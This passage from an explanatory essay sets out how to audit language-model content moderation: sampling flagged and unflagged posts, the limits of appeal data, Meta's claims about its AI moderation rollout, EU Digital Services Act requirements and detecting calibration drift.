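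1. Draw a random sample from each group and record how many posts the whole group contains.
2. Remove the model's verdict, score and explanation, then shuffle the two samples together so that labellers can't guess the verdict from the batch.
3. Give labellers the current policy and the full thread, even if the model saw only the post. A removal that is wrong for lack of context is still wrong.
4. Where a label differs from the model's verdict, get a second label, and a third if the two people disagree. Mix in some undisputed posts, or the second labeller will know that something is amiss.
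5. Multiply each error rate by the size of its group, then repeat the calculation for each language, each group that posts discuss and each type of harm.

Suppose a model judges a million posts in a week and flags 20,000 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Posts labelled | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes found | 90 harmless posts | 20 harmful posts |
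| Estimated mistakes in the whole group | 1,800 | 1,960 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 91%. The model caught about 18,200 harmful posts and missed 1,960, so its miss rate is about 10%. Auditing only the flagged posts would have revealed the model's precision but none of the posts it missed.

Meta estimates the precision of its removals in much this way. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes labelling samples of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties, but doesn't mention hiding the original decision from them. For missed harm, Meta relies on prevalence. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the prevalence sample than a post seen once. This works well for measuring what users are exposed to, but a threat that only its target reads would almost never be sampled,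 so a platform also needs a sample in which every post has the same chance of being included.

High overall precision can hide low precision in one language. If 95% of removals are in languages where precision is 93%, and the other 5% are in a language where it is 53%, overall precision is still 91%. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites leaked documents showing that Meta's older terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

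Measuring precision separately for each language and type of harm takes many labels. With 100 labelled flags, an estimate of 91% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Labelling that many for each combination of 20 languages and five types of harm would require 10,000 flags. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that when a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. This fills the gap but hides any problem specific to the rarer harm.

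### How many unflagged posts to read

If one unflagged post in *k* is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful posts in a random sample of *n* is (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about three times *k*. Measuring the rate takes many more posts than finding a single example, because even a sample with 25 harmful posts leaves a typical sampling error of about a fifth of the rate.

| Harmful share of unflagged posts | Posts to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Posts to read to find about 25 |
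|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |

Labellers' mistakes can outnumber the system's real misses. If one in 1,000 of the posts the system judged harmless is harmful, a sample of 10,000 such posts contains about ten misses. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless posts as harmful, they will report about 100 false misses as well. Each apparent miss therefore needs a second label.

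Auditors can save some reading by using the model's scores. Suppose that 1,600 of the 1,960 missed posts in the example are among 40,000 posts that scored just below the threshold, and the other 360 are scattered among the remaining 940,000. If auditors read 5,000 posts from each group and scale up each result separately, the typical error of the estimate falls from 22% to about 14%.

Most of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring posts, where the sample would contain about two misses. Even if it contained none, there could still be more than 500 in the whole group. These misses are the harmful posts that the model was most confident were harmless, so an audit that skips low scores to save time will miss the worst overconfidence.

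If a platform gives all this reading to another language model, and that model misreads the same posts as the moderating model, those errors won't be counted. Meta announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. A platform can guard against shared errors by having people label a random part of the sample without seeing either model's answer.

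### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Counting successful appeals takes much less work than auditing a sample, but it reveals only the mistakes that someone contested and the platform admitted. In the example, the platform wrongly removed 1,800 posts. If users appeal a tenth of those removals and win 30% of the appeals, there are 54 successful appeals. That is 0.27% of all removals, whereas the true error rate is 9%.

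The success rate among appeals is no better an estimate. If 5% of the authors whose posts did break the rules also appeal, and all of them lose, about 5% of appeals succeed. If authors appealed at different rates, the figure could just as easily be far above 9%. Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful posts that stayed up.

Automated appeals make the numbers even harder to interpret. If the software that reviews appeals tends to repeat the original misreading, and reverses only 10% of the mistakes instead of 30%, successful appeals fall from 54 to 18. The platform would seem to have improved threefold even though it made the same number of mistakes.

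*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal. In March, Meta accused her of fraud and flagged her accounts for deletion. An automated appeal failed a week later, and the reply said she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and for human review of appeals. The petition is evidence of a real grievance, but it doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

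Even a real fall in mistakes may only mean that a platform is enforcing its rules less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Social Media Today objected that a platform that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, and a platform can then measure how common those errors are in a random sample.

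### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for content enforcement over the next few years, each only once it had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company would rely less on outside contractors, but people would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The new systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

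Meta's rollout was fast. By June, about half of the review requests that people used to handle were going to language models, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Fortune article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

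Meta's March announcement gave results only for particular tasks. In one test, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's best-known claim, an overall comparison with humans, came later in statements to the press. In the version it gave the Guardian in November, Meta said that "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when enforcing its rules, while finding 10% more actual violations.

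*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff gave the Guardian a quite different account. They said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they shouldn't. Some of the remaining teams had half their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. One employee called the situation "really a mess". The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an earlier Financial Times report in which an insider said the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts and oversight was too thin for such a rapid change.

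These accounts are anonymous and include no counts, so they can't disprove an average, but the accounts and the average could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 in widely used languages and 20 in less common ones. A model that makes 47 mistakes in the widely used languages and 40 in the less common ones makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but twice as many in the less common languages.

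### What the 13% does not settle

Meta has not said which posts it tested. A random sample of all posts, a sample of user reports and a sample of obvious scams would give very different results, and only some of these samples would include many posts like the neighbour's remark about "them".

The standard of correctness is almost as vague. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is reasonable for clear rules, but experienced people also disagree about veiled threats and irony. The models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If reviewers habitually misread a dialect, a model that repeats their mistake could be marked correct.

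It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. If a mistake is a wrongful removal, and reviewers remove 910 posts correctly and 90 wrongly, the claim implies about 1,001 correct removals and 78 wrongful ones. Precision would rise from 91% to about 93%, a modest but worthwhile improvement. The total number of wrongful removals could still rise if the platform uses the extra capacity to remove many more posts.

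Neither percentage shows how confident the models were when they were wrong. This matters because EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes Meta using language models to take posts out of the human review queue when the company is sure they break no rule. A post that does break a rule would therefore miss human review if a model was wrongly confident that it didn't.

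The figures may not describe the current model. The Decoder's article reported the 13% and 10%, and also that Meta had recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. A spokesman repeated both percentages in July, and in November Meta attributed them to its "latest tests". The two models might have performed identically, but nobody outside Meta can tell without dates and model names for the tests.

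Meta's regular reports give better evidence about the platforms as a whole. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in that quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. So Instagram's removals seem to have become more accurate during the rollout, and the figures show no sign of a general collapse in accuracy.

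But these figures combine results from language models, older software and people, across all types of harm. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter and fewer than ten million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so precision on spam largely determines the overall figure. Meta warns against applying that figure to violence. Outside checks have also been limited. Facebook acknowledges in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that the advisers who reviewed its methods in 2019 had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics.

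### Which mistakes came from a language model?

Press coverage often treats every automated mistake at Meta as a failure of its new AI. The reported causes are more varied:

| Case | Reported cause | Evidence that a language model misjudged a post |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing some posts by Brazil's President Lula, October 2026 | "Technical errors", according to Meta | None so far |
| A comment calling Lula's rival a "future prisoner" appeared as "future president" | Automatic translation | A language error, but not a moderation verdict |
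| Suspension of the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes | First unusual posting rates, then a security alert about an automated tool reading profiles | None under either explanation |
| Five account bans raised by the New York Times | Older moderation tools, according to Meta | None, if Meta is right |
| A brief doubling of wrongful removals in late 2025 | A bug | None |
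| Harmless posts removed or hidden, according to staff | Language models | Direct accusations, but no posts or counts to check |

Wallace's article covers the cases from Brazil and No Kings, in which Meta's automation wrongly restricted political speech during election campaigns. That is serious whatever the software, but the cases don't show that a language model read too much into a post. Meta's explanations are open to doubt. Its explanation for No Kings changed overnight, and Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that errors which differed by candidate undermined the company's account of technical faults. The electoral court had not yet decided on a fine when Wallace wrote in early November.

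Outsiders can't settle such disputes without Meta's records. For every restriction, a platform should therefore log which system made the decision, the system's version, and whether a person saw the case. If the system was a language model, the log should also include the prompt and score. Auditors could then calculate separate error rates for language models, spam filters, security alerts and other systems.

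### What the EFF recommends and what European law requires

York and McSherry accept that automated moderation will stay, partly because it spares people from viewing horrific material. They make eight recommendations. Companies should:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in less-resourced languages, vulnerable communities and conflict zones
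- let users appeal and supply context, with prompt decisions by human moderators
- assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside contractors to the same standards

Lawmakers should avoid laws that in effect require automated moderation, and should not dictate design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular speech.

Human appeals would help people like Hanson, and letting them supply context would address a common cause of misreadings. Meta's plan to automate 90% of some reviews is hard to reconcile with helping moderators instead of replacing them. The recommendations are less specific about measurement. York and McSherry endorse the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that allow automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. They don't say how high, or ask companies to sample the posts that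 their systems left up. More detailed guidance may come from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced new research on the subject in October.

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to describe how they use automated moderation and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Meta (2025) organises its report on Facebook for the first half of 2025 around these articles and Article 24.

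The law does not prescribe a way to measure accuracy, so a platform could report the share of automated removals it later reversed, a figure with all the weaknesses of appeal data. The breakdown does not have to cover languages such as Arabic and Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak but are not official EU languages. These articles also do not require platforms to publish how well calibrated their systems are.

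Article 20 also forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. If no person reviewed Hanson's appeal from Portugal, Meta may have breached that rule. It would also have gone against its own promise that people make the final decision on disabled accounts.

### When an old calibration stops working

A system's calibration can become inaccurate as posts change, for example when new slang gives old words new meanings. York and McSherry note that shifts in language have made some labelled datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili inaccurate. Meta says its new systems can adapt to changing code words, but it has published no error rates for these systems.

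Events also affect what posts mean and how common harmful ones are. "We all know what happens next" is more likely to be a threat after an attack on a hostel than it was the week before. Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook, from about 0.155% to 0.205% in the first half of 2026, to real-world events. For a rise of that size, the prevalence correction described earlier would change a calibrated score of 0.50 to about 0.57.

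Even if the posts stay the same, switching models, as from Gemini to Muse Spark, makes previously set temperatures and thresholds unreliable. A small edit to the prompt can do the same. The labels can also change. Meta reported higher prevalence of several harms in 2025 largely because it had retrained its reviewers and changed how they worked.

A platform can distinguish these causes by keeping a fixed set of old posts and comparing it with a fresh random sample each month:

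| What changes | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's scores on the fixed posts | A new model, a new prompt or a bug | Restore the old version, or fit the correction again |
| People's labels on the fixed posts | New guidelines or training for reviewers | Relabel the old sample before comparing dates |
| Accuracy at a given confidence on fresh posts, with both of the above steady | New slang, topics or prevalence | Label recent posts and fit the correction again |

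The fresh sample doesn't have to be huge to catch a serious change. Among 200 verdicts given at 0.95 confidence, about ten should be wrong if the confidence is accurate. Twenty or more errors would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But a team that checks 100 combinations of language and harm every week, and reacts to any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time or less, will get about five false alarms a week. It should therefore check every alarm with a second sample.

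Monthly samples are too slow to catch some failures. The bug that doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025 lasted only briefly, so it might not have shown up in a quarterly precision figure. The number of flags, the average score and the number of posts sent to reviewers can be tracked daily with almost no effort, because they need no labels. A sudden jump in any of them is a reason to label some posts that day.

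Random samples are also likely to miss a new slur that appears in one post in 100,000. Users who report posts and people who know the community will usually notice it sooner, and the team can then search for the word and label the posts it finds. This requires people who still read posts. If a platform sends reviewers only the posts its model classifies with low confidence, it will stop getting labels for the high-confidence ones, which may include posts containing a word whose meaning has changed.
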